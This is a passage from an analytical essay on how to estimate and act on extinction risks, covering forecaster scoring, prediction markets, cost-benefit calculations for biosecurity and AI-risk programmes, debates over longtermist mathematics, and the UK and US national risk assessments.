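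Another problem is that a forecaster may know something the other team doesn't, and would lose money by using it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This argument works for facts that one person can find and share with the team, but less well for an unusual judgement about AI that others can read and reject. A forecaster who holds such a judgement will score better by keeping it out of the forecast.

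Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, about four weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups and promised the first prizes for accuracy, the second prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third prizes drawn by lot. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which accounted for how uncertain people were, the first group did slightly better than the second.

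*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the results very promising but points out that the experiment wasn't really reciprocal, because the participants predicted the forecasts of a panel that didn't predict theirs. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so reality still influenced the forecasts that participants were trying to match. No panel has a comparable incentive to be right about extinction.

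In another study, two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American lives various Covid policies would save. Nobody could observe the same pandemic with and without each policy, so the review treats this study as a demonstration of how to use reciprocal scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as a case where reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, but that finding comes from the four-week forecasts.

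Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. This is true only while the accurate answer is the most obvious one to aim for. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the XPT has published its medians, which gives future participants an easier target. Someone who wants to predict other forecasters' estimates for extinction by AI could start from 0.38% and barely adjust it. If estimates in the next tournament fall in a narrower range, the only reason may be that participants have read the XPT's results.

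### Betting on extinction

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, a dollar if an event happens. If the contract sells for 20 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as roughly 20% likely, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by correcting it. Continual price changes also give traders quick feedback. Karger and colleagues still prefer polls that score each forecaster, because polls have done better than markets on questions lasting months or years and are better at identifying skilled people.

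A more basic problem with using markets to forecast extinction is that a contract that pays a dollar if everyone dies is worthless even to someone certain it will happen, because nobody will be there to pay or collect. Its price should be close to zero whatever the risk is.

A pessimist could instead take the money now and repay it with interest if humanity is still here in 2100. But we could learn very little about the risk from the repayment. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance should accept an interest rate only about 0.014 percentage points a year above the rate on an ordinary loan. Someone who gives it a 6% chance should accept a rate about 0.084 points above it. Doubts about whether the borrower's grandchildren would pay would affect the rate far more.

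Markets can price events that might lead to extinction, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, but they are harder to use for learning how a policy would change the risk. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking forecasters how many people will die of Covid if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so forecasters could expect more deaths with the rule than without it even if they were sure that masks save lives. A market on whether nuclear war will happen with and without an emergency arms treaty could mislead in the same way, because leaders might sign the treaty only after a frightening crisis.

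Even a bet that everyone honoured wouldn't settle the argument. The XPT's experts gave humanity a 94% chance of surviving to 2100 and its superforecasters gave it 99%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.05 to one.

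## Whether a decision changes when the estimate changes

A government deciding whether to pay for a safety programme may not need to know whether 6% or 1% is the better estimate of extinction risk, because the programme could be worth its cost at either figure. Baum wanted analysts to ask first whether a number would affect a decision, and officials can similarly look for the estimate at which their choice would reverse.

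### A billion-dollar programme

To compare costs and benefits by expected value, economists multiply each possible benefit by its probability, add up the results and set the total against the cost. Suppose a $1 billion programme would remove 1% of the risk of extinction this century, so that a risk of 10% would fall to 9.9%. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now,

expected lives saved = 8 billion × risk × 1%

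| Risk this century | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Cost per life if the programme removes only 0.01% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 13.3 million | $75 | $7,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 800,000 | $1,250 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | $12,500 | $1.25 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | $125,000 | $12.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 80 | $12.5 million | $1.25 billion |

American agencies use the "value of a statistical life" to decide whether such costs are reasonable. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. At that value, the programme is worth its cost if the risk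 is above about 1 in 1.1 million.

Estimates of 1%, 6% and 19% therefore all lead to the same choice. So do the estimates for engineered pandemics that differ by a factor of 33,000, if the programme would remove 1% of that risk. Saving a life would cost $375 at Ord's one in 30 and $12.5 million at Pamlin and Armstrong's one in a million. But the two answers the Forecasting Research Institute got from the public lead to opposite choices, because saving a life would cost $250 if the risk is 5% and nearly $190 million if it is 1 in 15 million.

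Agencies also disagree about the value of a life, but that matters less. In its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013*, the transport department set a value of $9.1 million and told analysts to also test $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Across that range, the point at which the decision reverses would vary only from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in a million. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its own recent guidance on the subject, partly because the guidance could appear to inflate benefits.

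The decision depends more on who is paying and what else they could buy. An agency that counted only the roughly 340 million people in the United States would reject the programme at any risk below about 1 in 48,000. A donor might compare the programme with bed nets. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), cites a figure from the charity evaluator GiveWell of about $5,000 for each life that bed nets save from malaria. At that price, the donor would choose the programme only if the risk were above 1 in 400. They would therefore choose it at the superforecasters' estimate of 1% for extinction from any cause, but not at Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

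The calculation also assumes that extinction would happen immediately. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum essay, estimates that if everyone died tomorrow, 7.6 billion people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years. If everyone had exactly 32.5 years left and the disaster could come at any time in the century, the average loss would be only about five years, because the disaster would probably come after they had died of something else. The benefit to people now alive would then be about one-sixth as large.

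### The change in risk

The 1% reduction in this example is invented, and the figure for a real programme would be about as uncertain as the risk itself. If the programme removes only 0.01% of the risk, the choice reverses at an extinction risk of about 1 in 11,000.

At $14.2 million a life, the programme is worth the money if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least nine in a billion. A small risk that is easy to reduce may therefore justify the spending when a large one that nobody knows how to reduce does not. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, which is 100,000 times his estimate for asteroids. If $1 billion would remove half the asteroid risk, a programme on AI would have to remove one part in 200,000 of the AI risk to do as much good with the same money. We can't tell from Ord's estimate whether anybody can achieve even that small reduction.

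A programme can also make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on AI would do so, and some people worry that technology for deflecting asteroids could be used to aim them at Earth. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by 1% and a 40% chance of increasing it by 1%. On average it reduces the risk by 0.2%, and the choice reverses when the estimated risk is about 1 in 230,000. If the chances are even, the programme has no expected benefit, however large the risk is.

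Multiplying an average risk by an average reduction can also mislead. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In one, the risk is 10% and the problem is so hard that the programme achieves nothing. In the other, the risk is 0.1% and the programme removes 2% of it. The average risk is about 5% and the average reduction is 1%, which suggests that the programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.001 points, because the programme works only when the risk is small.

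### Three models of biological extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, did this kind of calculation for diseases that could end humanity. They estimated the risk in three ways and called the results rough first guesses.

Their first model takes the Oxford survey's medians of 0.05% for natural pandemics and 2% for engineered ones.

The second estimate starts from Casagrande's study of laboratory research, which put the chance of an accidental pandemic from American laboratories at 0.002–0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed the United States does a quarter of the research. They also assumed that each pandemic had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity or permanently destroying civilisation, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary. This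 puts the chance of such a catastrophe at between 1.6 and 80 in a million per century.

The third model extends a power law. For biological and chemical terrorism, the chance that an attack kills at least 5 billion people is

(5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 1 in 71,000

With one attack a year, and a 10% chance that such an enormous attack leads to extinction, the risk from terrorism is about 140 in a million per century. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 50 in a million. With a power of −1.4, which Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorist attacks of all kinds, the terrorism figure would be about 500 million times lower.

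On the cost side, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that $250 billion would keep human and animal health systems worldwide at minimum international standards for a century. The World Bank thought such standards would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that they would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design a disease to defeat medicine. They calculated

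cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

where C is the $250 billion, N is the expected number of extinctions per century, L is the number of life-years that an extinction would destroy, and R is the 1% reduction. For L they assumed that humanity would otherwise continue at 10 billion people for 1.6 million years, and rounded the total to 10^16 life-years.

They also repeated the calculation with a discount rate of 5% a year, which makes benefits in the distant future count for almost nothing.

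| Model | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, counting future generations | Cost per life-year, discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey | 0.05–2% | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Laboratory pandemics | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Power law | 0.005–0.014% | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Rich countries commonly treat a measure as good value if it costs less than $100,000 per healthy year of life. With future generations included, the spending meets that standard under every model, even though the highest risk estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. With discounting, it meets the standard under the survey model but not under the other two. It is then good value only if the risk is above about 1 in 3,800 per century, so officials who discount the future need to know which model is closest to the truth.

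Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that even at the discounted costs, preventing extinction is a better use of a biosecurity budget than preventing small attacks. This is true for attacks that kill a handful of people, which they estimate cost $25 million or more per life-year to prevent. It is doubtful for disasters that kill tens of thousands, because their estimate there is $250,000 to $2.5 million, below much of the laboratory model's range for preventing extinction. Their assumption that better health systems would remove 1% of the extinction risk matters as much as any of the three risk estimates, and they had no data for it. They recommend more research before anyone commits large sums.

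### Future generations and Pascal's wager

Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, think many measures against these risks would probably pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The case for giving extinction special priority goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. The difference between peace and the 99% war is much larger than the difference between the two wars if we count only people now alive, but smaller if we count everyone who might ever live, because survivors of the 99% war could have descendants for millions of years.

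Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 10^16 life-years, about 40,000 times the 247 billion that present people have left. If we multiply the benefits of the billion-dollar programme by 40,000, the risk at which the decision reverses drops from 1 in 1.1 million to about 1 in 45 billion. Even Grilo's estimate for nuclear war, which comes to about 1 in 1.7 billion per century, would then justify a programme that removed 1% of that risk.

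Critics compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 1.7 billion and the programme removes 1% of it, the chance that the money prevents extinction is 1 in 170 billion, and the programme looks worthwhile only because the number of future people is so large.

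The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that the real chances are not that small. A person who cycles 35 miles has about a one in a million chance of dying, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. Greaves and MacAskill consider it plausible that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a December 2025 blog post by Thorstad, discusses this reply and lists the thresholds below which various thinkers would ignore a probability. Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 in 10^16.

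The reply works better when the estimate of extinction risk is higher. At a risk of one in six, the billion-dollar programme has a 1 in 600 chance of saving humanity, which is nothing like Pascal's wager. At a risk of one in a million, the chance falls to 1 in 100 million, which Borel would ignore. People who count future generations can therefore approve the programme at almost any estimate, but at low estimates they have to justify it by a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and many people reject that reasoning.

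Another objection to Pascal's wager is that there might be a god who punishes believers. In the same post, Thorstad imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and points out that we could invent any number of good and bad futures. We can choose between them only by arguing about which are more likely. The philosopher Richard Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) had already allowed for possibilities that cancel each other out, and Chappell replied in a comment that the carols are far less credible than a long and good future. Thorstad and Chappell therefore disagree about the probabilities, though both accept that they have to be defended.

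### How a high risk can make safety worth less

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that, for people who count the distant future, preventing extinction may be less valuable, rather than more, when extinction is more likely. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, saving it in this one may only postpone its end briefly.

Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is

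v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life (4v) if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 centuries (999v) if the risk is 0.1% per century.

Suppose we can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but can't affect later risks. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for the ones after it, which adds up to v ÷ r. The value of the action is therefore

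(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = fv

Because the risk cancels out of the formula, halving a risk of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%. But removing a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v if it starts at 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it starts at 20%. Which version applies depends on how hard it is to reduce large risks compared with small ones, and we can't work that out from the formula.

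This is a strong argument against claiming both that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, but a much weaker one against spending the money. If a century of human life means 10 billion people living for 100 years, its value v is a trillion life-years. A $1 billion programme that removed 1% of this century's risk would then save 10 billion life-years at 10 cents each, whatever the risk was. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year, which the programme would match by removing just one part in 100,000 of the risk. On this model, the decision depends entirely on the fraction of the risk that the programme removes.

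### Three mistakes

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies similar reasoning to published calculations. The first mistake is to assume that a small change in the total risk over all future time would be easy to achieve. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support 10^16 future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. But he assumed a future of a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century.

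The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that if disease doesn't kill us, we will be around for more than a million years. If all the risks together come to 20% per century, the expected future shrinks from about 10,000 centuries to five, and preventing extinction by disease this century becomes 2,000 times less valuable. The cost per life-year rises to between $250 and $10,000 under the survey model, between $60,000 and $3.1 million under the laboratory model, and between $36,000 and $100,000 under the power law. (Thorstad gives $1,000 instead of $10,000 because he copied the lowest risk in the survey model as 0.5% instead of 0.05%.) The cost is now above the $100 benchmark under all three models, though under the survey model it is still well below $100,000.

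The third mistake is to count the people the Earth could support instead of the people who are likely to be born. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the world's birth rate settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live. Counting future generations as well as people alive today would then make extinction less than five times as bad as counting only people alive today. But it's hard to be confident that birth rates will stay below replacement for thousands of years.

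Thorstad also reworks a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on people alive today. In Tarsney's version, preventing extinction is the better use of the money if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad assumes that people settle other planets more slowly, that threshold falls to about 0.15%. A higher estimate of later risk therefore counts against spending on prevention here, whereas a higher estimate counted in favour of the billion-dollar programme.

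### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad's formula assumes the risk stays the same forever. Ord and many others think we are living through a dangerous period that will end, an idea known as the time of perils. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% in every century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16v instead of 0.1v. If the later risk is 0.01%, the same action is worth 160v. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value returns to 0.1v, because we would almost certainly die out before it ended.

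Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how that would make extinction thousands of times less likely. For example, if all countries acted as one, they would care about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. But China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would give either of them less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction.

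Leopold Aschenbrenner's more detailed argument uses an economic model in which, as people grow richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology, and that it assumes society spends the best possible amount on safety. He leaves aside the possibility that a powerful AI could end the danger by controlling every other threat.

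Thorstad's critics answer that they need to show only that the danger might pass. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping one disaster. Preventing the disaster would then be 1/100 as valuable as if safety were guaranteed, a reduction that hardly matters if the future could contain 10^52 people. A commenter objected that in ordinary life, the bigger the reward somebody offers, the less likely they are to deliver it. Another pointed out that the case now needs several extra assumptions, and that nobody has made a serious calculation that includes them all.

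*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum essay, points out that a constant rate also represents our uncertainty poorly. At the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 1 in 22,000. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true rate is at least ten times lower, and at 0.01% a year the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, almost all of which comes from the possibility that Ng is right. The essay adds that some risks may occur only once. If people build a superintelligent AI and survive, they may not face that danger again.

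A commenter on Chappell's essay pointed out that the risk could also fall gradually, in inverse proportion to the number of centuries that have passed. If it is 20% this century, 10% in the next, 6.7% in the one after and so on, humanity has about a 3% chance of lasting a billion years. The expected future is then about 430,000 centuries instead of four, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 10,000v. Even someone who gave this pattern a 1% chance would have to value that reduction at about 100v, a thousand times what the constant-risk formula gives.

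Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that this 1% needs an argument. The time of perils hypothesis combines the claims that the risk is very high now, will fall soon, will fall a long way, and will stay low for perhaps a million years. He sees no obvious reason to give the combination a chance of 1%, or even 1 in 100,000. He also warns that people who answer every objection with "but there's some chance" are multiplying small probabilities together, and that after a few such multiplications even an enormous future no longer matters.

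The warning is justified for anyone who relies on 10^52 people, but the gradual decline in risk needs fewer assumptions than the combination Thorstad attacks. He would have to give that decline a probability below about 1 in 100,000 to reduce the value of the action to about 0.1v, and his doubts about wisdom and economic growth don't justify a probability nearly that low. For people who count the distant future, the value of the programme depends more on whether the risk will fall after this century than on whether it is 1% or 20% now, but hardly any published estimates cover later centuries.

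## Ways to decide without a single probability

Published estimates of extinction risk from engineered pandemics can lead to opposite decisions. A $1 billion programme that removed 0.01% of the risk would be worth its cost at Ord's estimate but not at Pamlin and Armstrong's. Economists and risk analysts have proposed several rules for deciding without agreeing on a probability.

### The worst case and the greatest regret

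In an example with invented numbers, a government fears that someone will release an engineered virus in the next ten years. It can do nothing new, build spare vaccine factories for $100 billion, or build the factories and fit air filters in public buildings for $450 billion in total. A release would do $1,000 billion of damage if the government did nothing new, $400 billion if it had the factories, and $30 billion if it had both. The table shows the price of the measures plus the damage, in billions of dollars.

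| Policy | Cost without a release | Cost with a release | Expected cost if a release has a 10% chance | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 520 |
| Factories | 100 | 500 | 140 | 100 |
| Factories and filters | 450 | 480 | 453 | 450 |

A government that minimizes expected cost does nothing new, because that policy has the lowest expected cost, 100. A government that minimizes the worst-case cost chooses the factories and filters, because the most they could cost is 480, compared with 500 or 1,000 for the other policies.

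Regret is the difference between what a policy costs and what the best policy would have cost in the same circumstances. If there is no release, doing nothing was the best policy, so a government that built the factories has a regret of 100. If there is a release, having both was the best policy, so a government that did nothing has a regret of 1,000 − 480 = 520. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose greatest regret is smallest, which here means building the factories.

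The worst-case rule is hard to defend in this example. Adding the filters costs an extra $350 billion if nothing happens and saves only $20 billion if something does. The rule also gives no guidance when every policy has the same worst outcome. If a virus might get past both vaccines and filters and kill everyone, the worst case is extinction whatever the government does.

Minimax regret gives a more sensible answer here, but it doesn't depend on how likely a release is. If the chance were one in a million, the rule would still favour spending $100 billion on factories that would prevent an average of $600,000 of damage. Officials could avoid this by leaving such an unlikely release out of the table, but then they would have to judge its probability.

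### Policies that hold up across a range

Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for problems like this. Analysts calculate how each policy would perform under many assumptions, find the assumptions under which it performs badly, and try to redesign it. They prefer a policy that does fairly well under all the assumptions to one that does best under a single estimate and badly under others.

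If experts agree only that the chance of a release is between 1% and 30%, doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 billion to $300 billion, and building the factories has one of $104 billion to $220 billion. At a 30% chance, the expected cost of doing nothing is $80 billion higher than that of building the factories, while at a 1% chance it is $94 billion lower. By the regret rule, the government should do nothing, because the most it could lose by choosing the wrong policy is then $80 billion instead of $94 billion.

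If the top of the range is 40% instead of 30%, doing nothing could cost $140 billion more than the factories, and the government should build them. People who couldn't agree on a probability may find it just as hard to agree on the highest one worth considering.

Redesigning the policy is more useful. If the factories could earn back $90 billion by making ordinary vaccines in normal years, they would be worth building at any chance of a release above 1 in 60, instead of 1 in 6. Across the range from 1% to 30%, they would cost at most $4 billion more than doing nothing. The experts would still disagree about the probability, but their disagreement would hardly affect the decision.

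### When the extremes have no limit

An upper limit is especially hard to choose when nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2008) argued that scientists are unsure how the climate works as well as how much it will warm, and that updating by Bayes' theorem doesn't remove this doubt. This doubt gives their forecasts a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as the outcomes get worse. Weitzman found that the tail can easily matter more than discounting.

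Under Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expected loss has no limit when the probability of larger losses falls too slowly to offset their size. A cost-benefit analyst would then have to recommend paying almost any price to reduce the danger slightly. The economist William Nordhaus (2010) agrees that ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied under those conditions.

The same thing can happen with engineered pandemics. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law for biological and chemical terrorism, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is x^(−0.5). If no attack can kill more than M people, then

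expected deaths per attack ≈ 2√M

If an attack can kill at most a million people, the expected deaths per attack are about 2,000. They rise to about 179,000 if the limit is 8 billion, and are infinite if there is no limit. Nobody has ever seen an attack that killed more than a million people, and only one attack in a thousand does so, but those attacks account for over 99% of the 179,000 expected deaths.

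In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agrees that Weitzman makes an important point about how analysts choose distributions, but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. The power law for attacks is an example. With Clauset and Woodard's power of −1.4, the expected toll would be only about 3.5 deaths per attack even if there were no upper limit, and there is one, because an attack can't kill more people than are alive.

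Nordhaus's reply makes the expected toll finite, but it still ranges from 3.5 to 179,000 deaths, depending on a slope that nobody can measure for the largest attacks. People who count future generations would also set the limit far above 8 billion. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its formal details. Nordhaus's objection does not refute one of those ideas, which is that an analyst's assumptions about unobserved extremes can determine the answer.

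### Precaution

Some people conclude that governments should act against such extremes without waiting for a reliable estimate. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed on a mild version of this principle for the environment. They should not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under stronger versions, nobody may carry out a potentially dangerous activity until they have shown that it is safe.

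The strong version of the precautionary principle seems to forbid the ferret experiments with bird flu, because the virus might escape. But if the research would help virologists spot dangerous viruses, a ban might leave the world less prepared for a natural pandemic. If an imaginable route to disaster is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids both the experiments and the ban.

Officials therefore have to ask which is more plausible, that the research causes a pandemic through a laboratory escape or that it helps stop a natural one. They can partly answer this without percentages by checking whether each step has happened before. Laboratory accidents and flu pandemics have both happened, so an escape is a serious possibility. But that doesn't show that an escape is more likely than a natural pandemic that the research could have helped to stop. The Rio Declaration's version of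 the precautionary principle calls for cost-effective measures, and nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of how large the risk is.

### A maximum tolerable risk

A government can also set a limit on acceptable risk, as Compton did for the first atomic bomb, and require whoever creates the risk to show that it is below the limit.

A regulator might require each laboratory that alters flu viruses to show that its chance of starting a pandemic is below one in a million a year. By Fouchier's estimate, his laboratory's risk is less than one 30,000th of that limit. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's, the risk at an ordinary biosafety level 3 laboratory is 100 to 1,000 times the limit. The regulator still needs an estimate to compare with the limit, and can't get one from experience. By the 3 ÷ n rule, laboratories would have to work for three million laboratory-years without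 causing a pandemic to show that the risk is that low.

The standard does settle who loses when the evidence is unclear. The laboratory can carry on while the experts argue if opponents have to prove that the work is dangerous, but it can't start until it has answered the objections if it has to prove that the work is safe. Fouchier's two factors of 100 depend on prompt detection, so he might have done better to improve the monitoring of staff than to refine his calculation, and a regulator would want to encourage better monitoring.

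Setting the limit is difficult too. Even at a limit of one in a million a year each, 30 laboratories would have a 0.3% chance of causing at least one pandemic in a century. A much lower limit might stop all the research, including the useful part, because nobody can be sure enough that a safety argument contains no mistake. The standard also works only on people who apply for permission, so it could bind laboratories and companies that make DNA to order, but not a terrorist working in secret.

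### The British risk register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, lists possible national emergencies and is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials score the impact and likelihood of each one from 1 to 5. They judge likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for deliberate attacks, because attackers' plans can change quickly.

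The last column of the table restates the five-year bands for a century, assuming that the risk stays the same.

| Likelihood score | Chance within five years | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 4% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 4–18% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 18–64% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 64–99.7% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 99.7% |

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5, or "catastrophic", for impact. Bands like these suit emergency planners, who can usually tell a 10% chance from a 0.1% chance but not from a 12% chance. The bands are too coarse for extinction, because the estimates for engineered pandemics from Ord and from Pamlin and Armstrong would both score 1.

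Officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes, so extinction would probably not be scored at all. Their pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. A government can prepare for a pandemic like that, so this approach avoids the trouble with the pure worst-case rule. But officials first have to decide how unlikely is too unlikely, and the verbal labels for probability don't help much. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) equates a 5–25% chance with "highly unlikely" on the scale that British intelligence analysts use, while the 2026 guide calls the same band "High".

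Officials can also choose the wrong scenario. Editions before 2023 based their pandemic scenario on a flu-like illness, but the pandemic that came was Covid. The UK Government now plans to consider several different scenarios when it assesses a risk's impact.

Officials have two ways of dealing with risks that are harder to quantify. For deliberate attacks, which have no steady frequency, analysts combine their assessments of the attackers' intent, the attackers' capability and the targets' vulnerability into a percentage. Officials can plot this percentage beside those for floods and heatwaves, but it remains a judgement. Officials also prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of essential services. Spare hospital beds and trained staff would be useful in an engineered pandemic even if nobody had listed it as a risk. This kind of preparation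 is close to robust decision making, but it works only for disasters that leave hospitals running.

A separate document, the *UK Government's Chronic risks analysis*, covers slower dangers, including 26 medium-term and long-term risks. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government already treats the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. The 2026 guide keeps AI in that category and defines chronic risks as challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. That definition fits a slow loss of influence to machines much better than a sudden disaster.

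### The American assessment

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress ordered an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The Act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, according to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, so it leaves out the permanent collapses that Bostrom and Ord include. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the work from a research centre that RAND runs, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reported the results. (The second author is Anu Narayanan, not the computer scientist who criticises AI forecasts.)

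The Act asked for likelihoods where they were "reasonably feasible and credible", and the answers vary a great deal in kind.

| Hazard | Likelihood reported by Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Impact of a body about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years |
| Supervolcanic eruption | About 1 in 15,000 a year |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Below 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% |
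| Engineered pandemic | Little evidence for assessing the risk |
| Catastrophe involving AI | Deeply uncertain |

Willis and colleagues give two main reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. First, the evidence for many of the risks is sparse, and they expect even structured surveys of experts to be inadequate for very new or poorly understood dangers. Second, the six hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". They instead ask the same questions about each hazard: how it could happen, what harm it would do, how good the evidence is and what people could do about it. Officials can then test a plan against each scenario and see where it fails.

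This method is good for finding weaknesses in a plan for responding to an engineered pandemic, such as relying on a vaccine to arrive before hospitals fill up. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend on fixing them. The list of possible measures also depends on probabilities, since it includes vaccinating people against the "likeliest threats".

Willis and colleagues recommend developing plans when adequate evidence supports the assessment, and funding research to reduce the uncertainty. If officials followed only that advice, they would plan for asteroids but only study engineered pandemics, and the evidence about an unprecedented attack may never become adequate. The researchers partly guard against this by also recommending that officials adapt their plans to uncertainties nobody can resolve, and they warn that low confidence in an estimate does not mean the probability is low.

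### Measures that help even if the risk is negligible

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates of AI risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Some measures against engineered pandemics would easily pass the same test, such as vaccine factories that pay for themselves in ordinary years and faster detection of outbreaks, because natural diseases kill people every year. Officials can justify these measures to a taxpayer who thinks that an engineered pandemic is science fiction, so the measures also meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for policies that reasonable people can accept.

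However, this test gives the feared catastrophe no weight when it is used alone. A government that used no other test would choose the same measures as one that was certain the risk was negligible, even though Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody knows how large the risk is.

Some measures are justified only if the risk is high. A permanent ban on making flu viruses more transmissible would give up whatever the research could teach us, and its main benefit would be to prevent an escape. If a pandemic would kill 140 million people, as Klotz supposed, a yearly risk of one in 33 billion per laboratory means about 0.004 expected deaths a year, while a yearly risk of 0.01% means 14,000. Officials therefore have to judge which figure is closer to the truth, because the ban would be hard to justify at the lower one and hard to oppose at the higher one.

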